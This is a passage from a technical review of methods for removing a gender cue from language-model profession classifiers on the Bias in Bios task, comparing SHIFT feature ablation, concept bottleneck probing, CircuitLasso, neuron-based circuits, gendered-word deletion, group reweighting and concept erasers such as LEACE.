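Concept bottleneck probing is a more serious alternative, because it needs neither an SAE nor gender labels. A person lists words related to the task, and the probe classifies each biography using only its similarity to those words. Marks and colleagues adapted the method from work on image models and used twenty words, ten medical (such as "triage" and "surgery") and ten academic (such as "tenure" and "sabbatical"). For each word, they took the model's activation at the word's last token and subtracted the average over all twenty words. They then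 computed the cosine similarity (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way) between each result and the biography's average activation, and trained a logistic regression on the twenty similarities.

The concept bottleneck reached 83.3% profession accuracy on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma, so a list of twenty relevant words is enough to get much of the improvement. On Pythia, gender accuracy was still 60.1%. One possible reason is that a language model's representation of "nurse" already includes an association with women, in which case the bottleneck would keep some gender information along with the profession.

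None of these comparisons includes the crudest alternative, deleting words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies before giving them to the model. This is an obvious thing to try because the circuit consists largely of pronoun and name detectors.

### Why ablation alone hurt Gemma

Concept bottleneck probing beat SHIFT without retraining by 14 points on Gemma. This comparison favors the bottleneck method, which trains a new probe on its twenty similarities, while SHIFT without retraining keeps an old probe fitted to activations that the model no longer produces. Retrained SHIFT is a fairer comparison, and it beat the bottleneck method by about 5 points on Gemma and 10 on Pythia.

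Still, the ablation did more damage to Gemma than to Pythia. Some loss of accuracy on male professors and female nurses is inevitable, since the classifier can no longer use gender to classify them. In Pythia, accuracy on these two groups fell from 99.3% to 92.5%, the same as the oracle's. In Gemma, it fell to 77.5%, far below the oracle's 95.6%.

Female professors and male nurses together averaged 74.5% accuracy, and one of these groups had the worst-group accuracy of 50.0%, so the other must have been at about 99%. This pattern suggests a misplaced cut-off, which had the same effect in the toy classifier of the previous section. Retraining fixed the problem and raised gender accuracy only from 51.5% to 52.4%.

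Accuracy before retraining is also sensitive to small changes in which features are ablated. The feature skyline's 43 Gemma features differ from the human selection by at most three, yet profession accuracy differed by almost 5 points between the two.

The size of Gemma's improvement, 27 points, needs a discount, since Marks and colleagues had picked the layer with the most room for improvement.

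### A faster variant and a larger model

Other researchers have since reused the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) compares Pythia classifier circuits built with a general SAE to those built with a specialised one. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single SAE of a newer design, such as TopK, can do well in an automated version of the task, whereas the original experiment used SAEs at many places in the model.

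Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, went further and replaced the circuit search. Their method, CircuitLasso, takes the SAE features at one layer, averages them over the tokens of a biography to get a vector $z$, and fits a sparse linear classifier to the profession labels $y$:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\min_{a} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y,\, a^\top z) + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

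The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second pushes most of the coefficients in $a$ towards zero, and the features worth inspecting are those with the largest remaining coefficients. Yin and colleagues picked the gender features by hand, set them to zero and gave the other feature values directly to the classifier. SHIFT instead puts the ablated activation back into the language model and runs the later layers on it.

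Guo and colleagues warned, as the previous section described, that scores computed from recorded activations can give a wrong idea of what an ablation will do. This matters little here because the classifier's score is a weighted sum of features, so setting one to zero changes the score by exactly that feature's coefficient times its activation. The classifier also doesn't receive the SAE error, so gender information can't reach it that way.

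When several features track gender, a sparse fit may give weight to only one of them, and the retrained classifier could then rely on the others. Little of this seems to have happened, since the gender score after retraining was between 50% and 53% in all three models that Yin and colleagues tested. The table gives the models' profession accuracies in percent, with the worst group in brackets.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
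|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 (24.4) | 69.6 (4.1) | 70.8 (23.4) |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 (67.7) | 90.1 (86.8) | 94.7 (91.5) |
| SHIFT | 88.5 (76.0) | 72.8 (43.7) | 77.1 (67.9) |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 (89.0) | 94.2 (92.4) | 96.0 (90.3) |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 (75.8) | 77.5 (50.5) | 81.5 (69.8) |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 (88.7) | 95.1 (92.9) | 96.9 (91.5) |
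| Oracle | 93.0 (91.4) | 95.1 (91.7) | 95.7 (90.5) |

The SHIFT figures for Pythia match the original ones to the decimal, so Yin and colleagues probably copied them. The figures for Gemma-2-2B differ and appear to come from a new run. A second team therefore raised the score from 69.6% to 94.2%, close to the original result, and saw the same drop before retraining. The score for Gemma-2-9B also dropped.

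CircuitLasso matches or slightly exceeds SHIFT's accuracy, but Yin and colleagues don't emphasize the difference and present the reduced computing time as their main result. Without retraining, SHIFT took 258 seconds on Pythia, 371 on Gemma-2-2B and 908 on Gemma-2-9B, while CircuitLasso took 37, 47 and 107. CircuitLasso is seven to eight times faster because it needs no backward passes through the language model. These times exclude the work of the person who reads the selected features. CircuitLasso selected 41 to 59 features, depending on the model, and SHIFT selected 49 to 71. At a minute per feature, reading them would take roughly 40 to 70 minutes, far longer than either computation. The speed would matter more if a language model read the features instead.

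Retrained SHIFT's lead over concept bottleneck probing shrank as the models grew, from 9.8 points on Pythia to 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but on the largest, the bottleneck method, which uses a list of relevant words instead of a dictionary of features, was nearly as good overall and did better on the worst group.

All of these results concern professors and nurses. This pair is probably an easy case, because the two professions share little vocabulary and the classifier still has plenty of other evidence once gender is removed. Surgeons and physicians would be harder to tell apart. The models are also small, with at most nine billion parameters. The people who judged the features in the original experiment already knew that gender was the cue to remove, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators.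 The second team also went looking for gender features, so its results do not resolve this concern.

### Were neurons abandoned too early?

Marks and colleagues also tried applying SHIFT to neurons, which would have made SAEs unnecessary, but gave up because they couldn't tell which neurons related to gender and which to profession. One neuron with a large effect on the profession classifier responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to sentences with capital letters or numbers. Another had positive activations on words starting with a capital letter and negative activations on many other words with no visible theme. Essentially all the neurons they examined were this hard to interpret. Raters gave the most influential neurons an average interpretability score of 36.0 out of 100, only slightly above the 32.6 for random neurons and well below the 52.8 for random SAE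 features.

The neuron skyline uses the gender labels to choose neurons, so nobody has to interpret them. It raised Pythia's profession accuracy only to 75.5% and made the Gemma classifier worse, with 5.6% accuracy on the worst group. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for predicting profession.

That may be right, but the skyline removed only as many neurons as SHIFT removed features. In the paper's own grammar experiments, ablating a few features eliminated the behaviour, whereas doing so with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Removing 43 neurons from Gemma was therefore unlikely to help much, however well they were chosen.

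The choice of neurons also matters. Marks and colleagues call any single number in an activation a neuron, including those in the residual stream and the attention output. An MLP also has a hidden layer, where it expands its input into a longer list of numbers, called hidden units. It applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, then mixes the results to produce its output. Applying the function separately encourages the units to take on distinct roles during training. No comparable function acts separately on the individual numbers in the output.

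Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the difference on the same grammar tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. SAE features still had a slight advantage over hidden units, but it disappeared when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP. This attribution method treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear on a given input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 hidden units accounted for nearly all of the model's performance, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

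This weakens the earlier finding that neuron circuits have to be very large. It does not show that people can interpret the neurons in a small circuit, which they must do to use SHIFT.

Readability became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misjudged neurons. Preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, called its poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

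Cammarata credits the change to better tools and more modern models, and thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one idea and extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how much weight an auditor gives to weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

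If this account is right, it could still be a problem for SHIFT. A neuron that spreads by association might well start by responding to women and come to respond to mostly female occupations too, which would combine the two things SHIFT has to separate. This is conjecture, but it would fit the finding that neurons involved in gender also helped classify profession.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model sends each token to a few of its many specialised MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given a short written description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly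 easy. Telling a neuron for nursing from a neuron for women in biographies of nurses would be much harder. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

On November 23, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic defended neurons on different grounds in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, which connects inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

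The qualification "at once" is important for SHIFT. A neuron that promotes one concept in some biographies and a different one in others would pass this test, but ablating it would remove both concepts.

The replies questioned how far the Goodfire results extend. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argued that how readable neurons look depends on the prompts a researcher examines. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. inneratom-ai announced a test of the 90% figure but had not published it by the end of November.

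Someone running SHIFT has to inspect the neurons one by one, so their absolute number matters more than their share. But these counts cover everything the model does with a token, and a profession classifier would depend on far fewer neurons.

Both sides could be right about what they saw, because they were partly looking at different things. Marks and colleagues studied single numbers from throughout a model with 70 million parameters, while the optimists of 2026 studied hidden units in models at least a hundred times larger.

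None of these works repeats the profession experiment with hidden units, which would be a direct test. Arora and colleagues used grammar tasks. Yin and colleagues left out the neuron version, citing its poor results in the original paper, although that paper reports neuron results only for the skyline. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took the most similar approach. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they promote, the same evidence a person uses in SHIFT, and used them to detect harmful text, steer models, audit finetuned models and study unlearning. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

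## Would deleting gendered words have worked as well?

Deleting gendered words worked as well on the professor and nurse task. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025), an Alignment Forum post, Tim Hua deleted the gendered words from the biographies, trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text, and matched the accuracy of SHIFT with retraining. Hua criticizes the test rather than SHIFT itself. If single words are enough to identify both a person's profession and gender, success on the task can't show that ablating features does more than hide the gendered words.

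### Ten features at the bottom of the model

A language model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, which holds one fixed vector $e_u$ for every token $u$ in its vocabulary. At this stage "she" has the same vector in every biography. A dictionary feature computed here can therefore depend only on the token, so ablating such features has the same effect as a fixed edit to the table. This is close to deleting the gendered words, except that an edited "she" stays in the text and keeps the rest of its vector.

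Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia-70M are in the embedding. Hua, who credits Diego Caples with first sharing the result, ablated only those ten and got 85.6% accuracy on the balanced set and 72.3% on the worst group. Ablating all 55 gave 88.5% and 76%, and ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Ablating the ten embedding features therefore worked slightly better than ablating the other 45 on the balanced set, and much better on the worst group.

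Karvonen and colleagues had already reported a similar experiment in an appendix, with a finer breakdown of where the SAEs were.

| Where features are ablated in Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 only | 81% |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| Layer 4, residual stream only, one TopK SAE | 90% |

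In both experiments, ablating either set of features alone gives more than four fifths of the improvement from ablating both. This is probably because the two sets carry the same signal at different points in the model. Later features that respond to "she" get much of their input from its embedding, so editing the embedding weakens them too, and ablating them directly has much the same effect.

It is a little strong to say that SHIFT "relies on" the embedding features, since it does fairly well without them. But a feature in layer 3 or 4 can also be a simple pronoun detector, so the good results without the embedding, including the 90% from a single newer SAE, don't show that the later features represent anything more abstract than words.

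### Deleting the words themselves

Hua then removed the pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the text, without using SAEs. The probe was still trained only on male professors and female nurses. The table compares the probe's accuracy with the Pythia results of Marks and colleagues. Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 4 is the fifth of six.

| Method | Layer the probe reads | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
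|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Word deletion | 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| SHIFT | 4 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 4 | 93.1% | 89.0% |

The best version of each method does equally well, and word deletion doesn't require a dictionary, attribution or someone to read 67 features. On layer 4, however, SHIFT with retraining beats word deletion by almost seven points. This may be because the model has inferred more about gender from the remaining text by layer 4, or because missing pronouns make sentences ungrammatical, which disturbs the later layers more than the early ones. Neither explanation has been tested.

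The choice of layer also affects how fair the comparison is. Someone with only the ambiguous set could not measure that layer 1 generalises better, and Hua gives no rule for choosing it without balanced data. Still, anyone who suspected that single words would be enough would have good reason to start with an early layer.

Anyone who deletes gendered words from the training data also has to delete them from every new text, a practical drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who deleted gendered words from the same dataset in 2019, trained a neural network on the censored text and then ran it on the intact text. The network gave a lot of attention to "she", which had not appeared in its training data, because its initial word vectors already related "she" to other words.

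### Averaging reduces a biography to word counts

The probes in all these experiments read an average over every token in the biography. When the average is over embeddings alone, the consequence is easy to write down. Let $n_u$ be the number of times that token $u$ occurs and $T$ the length of the text. The score of a probe with weights $w$ and constant $c$ is then

$$w \cdot \bar{x} + c = c + \sum_u \frac{n_u}{T}\,(w \cdot e_u)$$

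Every word has a fixed score, $w \cdot e_u$, and the biography's score is the average of its words' scores, so word order and context have no effect. Suppose that "she" and "patients" each score 30 towards "nurse", and all other words score zero. In a biography of 60 tokens with three uses of "she" and two of "patients", gender adds 1.5 to the score and profession adds 1. Deleting "she" removes the gender contribution and leaves the profession contribution almost unchanged.

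Hua found that such a probe can be good enough by itself. Probes on Pythia's embeddings worked less well, but on another model, a probe trained on averaged embeddings of the ambiguous set, with gendered words deleted, reached 92.7% on balanced data, even though no layer of the model had processed the text. The oracle for that model, with the words left in, reached only 89%. This gap of almost four points is a sign of how much these scores can vary with the random seed, and a good reason to ignore the half-point differences between SHIFT and word deletion.

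Deeper layers add information about context to the residual stream, but the original embeddings are still part of the probe's input. Averaging over tokens also means that a single "she" anywhere in the text contributes directly to that input. A probe on only the last token would get information about that word only if the model had moved it there.

### Cues that no short list of words covers

English marks gender with a handful of very common words, so it is an unusually easy cue to delete, but no list of words covers every cue. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted eleven pronouns and titles, plus the person's first name, from biographies and trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. The 42,000 training biographies had equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so occupation couldn't predict gender. A classifier that used only which words were present was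 right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The words that revealed the most about gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A longer deletion list could include those five, but many other words correlate weakly with gender, and De-Arteaga and colleagues judged that deleting them all would not be feasible. They compared the deletion to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes.

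Their occupation classifiers used these remaining cues. After the deletion, the neural network put more weight on "women" than before. The gaps between how often the classifiers correctly classified men and women in the same occupation shrank, but they still correlated with the occupation's gender balance. For the word-presence classifier, that correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

This is consistent with the 93.7%, because De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether any gender information was left, while Hua asked whether a classifier would depend on it. A classifier can distinguish professions as different as nursing and academia without relying much on faint traces of gender. The traces could matter more for separating physicians from surgeons, where De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that their classifier used gender.

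SHIFT should have an advantage with scattered cues like these because a single feature can cover many words. For example, one feature that Marks and colleagues ablated promotes "husband" and "née", which a list of pronouns would miss. But this broader coverage made no visible difference in classifying professors and nurses.

Some cues can't be removed by deleting words, however long the list. The same word may carry both the cue and the intended property. "Midwife", for example, indicates a person's job and also makes it more likely that the person is a woman. A cue may also depend on how words combine, as in reviews that call a product "not good" and "good, not cheap", which use nearly the same words to express different opinions. Irony is even harder to delete because it may involve no characteristic word. When a cue depends on word combinations or irony, it appears only after the model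 has interpreted the text, and a method that acts on activations could in principle remove it at that point.

One result from Karvonen and colleagues gives some limited evidence that ablating features can work where deleting words would be hard. Their probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so they reversed the task and ablated profession features to improve the classification of gender. Gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. Nobody could easily list all the words that suggest a profession. But these are the best scores from any of the SAEs they tried, and a simple word method would also work here if it kept only the pronouns.

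### What Marks concedes

Marks, first author on the original SHIFT paper, replied in the comments and accepted the main criticism, that a method given the same information as SHIFT can match it on this task. He also distinguished between two things that such an experiment can establish.

One claim is that the method works as intended. Retraining could have brought the bias back but didn't, and Hua's results don't contradict this finding. The other claim is that the method does better than simpler alternatives, which Marks says word deletion refutes.

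One argument for SHIFT is that word deletion happens to work on pronouns but would fail on other cues, while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them. Marks calls the claim about SHIFT shaky, because the method may have succeeded here only because it was equivalent to deleting words. If so, both methods could fail on the same cues. Marks considers the results without embedding features only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

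In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks illustrates the same worry with an example from image classifiers. Saliency maps are pictures that are supposed to show which parts of an image a network used. They looked convincing until researchers applied the technique to networks with random weights and got equally convincing pictures. The maps were apparently just tracing edges, which requires no understanding of the network. Marks will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails.

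*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* asks interpretability researchers to beat other methods in a "fair fight", where every method has the same information. Word deletion meets that condition because it uses no gender labels, and the person writing the word list needs to know only that gender is the cue, which the people judging SHIFT's features also knew. Marks and colleagues had compared SHIFT with concept bottleneck probing because they could think of no other reasonable method that worked under their assumptions. The essay sets a higher standard, which is to beat the best alternative that exists. Without restrictions, a rival could also collect or generate biographies that separate gender from profession, and Marks expects that SHIFT would then certainly lose.

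### Can inspection find a cue that nobody suspected?

According to the reply, SHIFT's one remaining advantage is that a person can read a circuit without already knowing about a cue, whereas deleting the cue's words requires knowing about it first. This could matter a great deal in practice, but an experiment with a planted cue gives no evidence for it.

Finding the cue here probably wouldn't require an SAE either. A probe on averaged embeddings gives every word a fixed score, so a researcher could weight each score by the word's frequency, sort the vocabulary, and read the top of the list. With this training data, "she", "her" and "his" would very probably be there. This takes less work than inspecting 67 features and would reveal the same problem.

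In a separate discussion, Marks was unsure whether interpretability is useful for finding spurious correlations, and noted that linear probes have also found them. The experiment seemed impressive because SHIFT can remove a known cue without labels that isolate it, but word deletion does the same on this dataset. Marks still thinks the conceptual case holds, because some cues may be impossible to isolate with data, but is less confident than before that SHIFT will work on a harder cue.

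A direct test would run both methods on a task where the cue isn't a short list of words. Marks suggested the Amazon reviews that Karvonen and colleagues had used, where the two properties are the product category and whether the review is favourable. The test would need a larger model than Pythia-70M, because that model's probes were poor at identifying the category. No such comparison seems to have appeared since. Karvonen and colleagues kept both datasets in *SAEBench*, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses a score adapted from SHIFT. That score runs from 0, when ablation recovers none of the accuracy lost to the cue, to 1, when it recovers all of it. An SAE can therefore score well even if deleting a list of words would have worked just as well.

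## How does feature ablation compare with concept erasure and retraining?

Deleting words works when a short list covers the cue. For other cues, the established methods use labels. Retraining fits the classifier to data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer, while concept erasure uses labels for the cue to remove it from the activations. Both work without an SAE, but neither can repair the classifier from the ambiguous set alone, because the gender and profession labels there are identical.

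### Retraining with the missing groups

The most direct remedy is to train on a balanced set. When each profession has as many women as men, gender doesn't help the probe predict profession. The oracle in the SHIFT experiments is a probe trained this way, and its accuracy was almost the same as that of SHIFT with retraining.

The oracle is also an example of last-layer retraining, which refits only the final linear layer of a biased network on balanced data. This can work because a biased network often represents both the intended property and the cue, but gives the cue too much weight. The final layer has few weights, so refitting it takes relatively little data.

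Someone with unbalanced data can reweight the groups instead of discarding biographies. If group $g$ has $n_g$ biographies and $\ell(x)$ is the loss on one of them, the reweighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{x \in g} \ell(x)$$

so each of the four groups counts equally. In the full data, one male nurse would count as much as 37 male professors. Sagawa and colleagues went further and trained against the loss of whichever group the model currently handles worst. All these methods use cue labels to form the groups, and they need at least a few members of each group. In the ambiguous set, two of the four $n_g$ are zero, and no weight can make up for that.

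Other methods infer the groups when cue labels are missing. A common approach is to train an ordinary classifier, treat its mistakes as the examples that break the correlation, and give them more weight. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use distances instead. If most professors in the training data are men and the model represents gender strongly, a female professor's activation can lie closer to the average nurse than to the average professor. In their simplified model of the data, each example has an intended feature of size 1 and a cue of size $B$, and the two agree with probability $\rho$. Examples that break the correlation lie closer to the wrong class average when

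$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$$

This holds for a cue twice as strong as the intended feature once the two agree more than 62.5% of the time. Li and colleagues then average the two inferred groups in each class with equal weight, learn a transformation that moves every example towards that average, and retrain the classifier. This improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 20% over standard training across several image and text tasks.

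However, this requires $\rho$ to be below 1. The ambiguous set has no female professors, so none can lie closer to the nurses, and if a classifier gets every biography right, there are no mistakes to reweight.

*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) starts from several labelled attributes and doesn't require knowing which are spurious. It estimates how much each attribute affects the task label, then penalises the classifier if changing the attribute in the input shifts its prediction by more or less than that estimate. The spurious cue must still be among the labelled attributes, and the method also requires copies of the inputs with the attribute changed. If gender and profession never vary separately, the labels can't be used to estimate their separate effects.

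### How LEACE erases a concept

Concept erasure changes the activations rather than the training data. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the component along the classifier's weights from every activation. It repeats this with new classifiers until prediction fails. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) replaces the loop with a two-player game, in a method called R-LACE. One player fits a linear classifier to predict gender as well as possible, and the other chooses a few directions to remove so that the classifier does as badly as possible.

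*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact solution that needs no search. It proves that linear classifiers can't predict a cue from activations if and only if every value of the cue has the same average activation. For gender, this means the average activation for women equals the average for men.

One direction of the proof follows from the convexity of the usual loss functions. Because they are convex, a linear probe's average loss on women is at least its loss at the women's average activation, and the same holds for men. If the two averages are equal, the probe does no better than a predictor that ignores the activations and gives everyone the probe's score at that shared average.

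Let $\delta$ be the women's average minus the men's, $\mu$ the average over everyone, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activation vary together. For a cue with two values, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction measures how far $x$ lies towards the women's side, and the formula subtracts that multiple of $\delta$. It maps both the women's average and the men's to $\mu$, so the two averages coincide. Of all linear maps with an added constant that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. It removes only one direction for a two-valued cue. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older Google language model, while INLP removed 360 and still had not erased the tags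 completely.

Fitting the formula requires gender labels, but applying it to a new biography does not. The guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used for fitting. A nonlinear probe may still recover gender. For example, if women are split evenly between −1 and +1 along some direction and men are all at 0, both groups have the same average, but a nonlinear probe can separate them by distance from 0.

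Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, refitting it each time because earlier erasures change the inputs to later layers. This procedure is the closest counterpart to SHIFT, which also intervenes at several layers.

They tested the single-layer version on Bias in Bios with all 28 occupations and BERT's last layer. Occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They measured bias as the root mean square, across occupations, of the difference between the shares of women and men in each occupation whom the classifier recognised correctly. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Retraining after SHIFT had no such effect, though the two experiments used different models, data and measures.

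### Erasers that also resist nonlinear probes

Newer methods also try to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the erased concept, usually with a larger loss in task performance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the average, look the same for men and women. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD works best after a first pass with LEACE.

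In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that turns each activation into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the code and the gender label. Because the decoder receives the gender label, the code doesn't have to contain gender, and a penalty pushes the code towards statistical independence from it.

The table shows results on Bias in Bios with BERT activations. The figures for Obliviator, another nonlinear eraser, come from Simai and colleagues, who give approximate values for both methods. The other rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who also reran two older erasers, FaRM and KRaM. Erasure is more complete when gender accuracy is closer to chance.

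| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

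The loss in occupation accuracy from nonlinear erasure has fallen quickly, from about 25 points with FaRM to about 6 with the newest method. But the theory behind the newest method assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when the two are entangled, no method can erase all of one and keep all of the other. Occupation and gender are somewhat entangled in the full dataset and completely entangled in the ambiguous set.

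### Why erasure fails on the ambiguous set

In the ambiguous set, every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. When LEACE makes the average representations of women and men equal, it therefore does the same for nurses and professors. After LEACE, no linear probe trained on this set can predict profession better than a constant answer, which scores 50% on the balanced set.

A more powerful eraser does not help here, because a code that is statistically independent of gender ($z$) is also independent of profession ($y$). Removing gender more completely therefore removes profession more completely too.

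The toy classifier from the explanation of SHIFT has two features, $g$ for gender and $p$ for nursing content, and its score for "nurse" is $3g + p - 2$. When LEACE is fitted on female nurses and male professors, it finds the difference $\delta = (1, 1)$ between the two groups and removes that direction, which combines gender and nursing content.

| Biography | $(g, p)$ before | $(g, p)$ after | Original score after erasure |
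|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0, undecided |
| Male professor | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0, undecided |
| Female professor | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, nurse |
| Male nurse | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1, professor |

The original classifier can no longer classify the people it used to get right, and it still misclassifies the others. Retraining can't help, because all the training biographies now have the same activations. Female professors and male nurses still have different activations, but the training data doesn't vary along the direction that separates them.

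SHIFT avoids this problem because it relies on its dictionary and a person's judgment, rather than the labels in the ambiguous set, to distinguish gender from profession.

### Strong but imperfect correlation

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that any association between cue and task, even an imperfect one, causes some conflict. Let $\beta$ be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. In the full data on these two professions, the shares are 24.4% and 2.6%, so $\beta$ is 0.22.

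Suppose a linear score averages $d$ points higher for nurses than for professors, and men and women in the same profession have the same average. Women then average $\beta d$ higher than men overall, because more of them are nurses. LEACE rules out any difference between the overall averages for men and women. So either $d$ is zero and the score is useless for telling the professions apart, or men and women in the same profession have different average scores. If the gap between professions is $d$ for both genders, women must average $\beta d$ lower than men in the same profession.

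With $\beta = 0.22$, this penalty is about a fifth of the distance between the professions, which a classifier can tolerate. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the penalty grows to the full distance, and female nurses overlap with male professors, as in the table above. The result also suggests why refitting brought back so much of the gap on Bias in Bios. A linear eraser that equalises the overall averages but keeps occupation readable must leave some gender information within occupations, and a new classifier can use it.

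He et al. propose equalising the averages for the cue separately within each value of the task label. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 showed a collapsed lung, and $\beta$ was about 0.77. Their version recovered most of the linear accuracy lost with LEACE.

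*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduced a different fix called SPLINCE. It makes the overall averages equal but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. A proof by He and colleagues implies that it too must leave gender information within professions.

Neither fix helps with the ambiguous set. The first fix needs both men and women within each profession, which this set lacks. SPLINCE would have to remove the covariance with gender while preserving the covariance with profession, but in this set the two are identical.

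### How removal can damage a classifier that was fair

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) found a problem at an earlier step, in the probe meant to locate the cue. A probe trained to predict gender may also put weight on profession, even when another feature predicts gender perfectly. Training favours a large distance, or margin, between the decision boundary and the examples closest to it. If profession agrees with gender on those examples, putting some weight on profession widens the margin.

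The probe's direction then captures partly gender and partly profession. Removing it takes away some of the profession signal, leaves some of the gender signal, and mixes the two in what remains. As a result, a classifier that used only profession can start to depend on gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the spurious cue, so a good method would have left them unchanged. In one task, the classifier had to recognise contradictions between sentences, and the cue was the presence of negation words. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between the cue and the label except zero.

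Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the spurious cue was sentence length, which agreed with the correct label in 80% of the data. The usual signal to stop is the first drop in accuracy. At that point, changing the cue shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal started. Adversarial training, which trains the network so that a probe cannot detect the cue, also failed to remove the cue fully, and it caused one classifier that had not used the cue to start using it.

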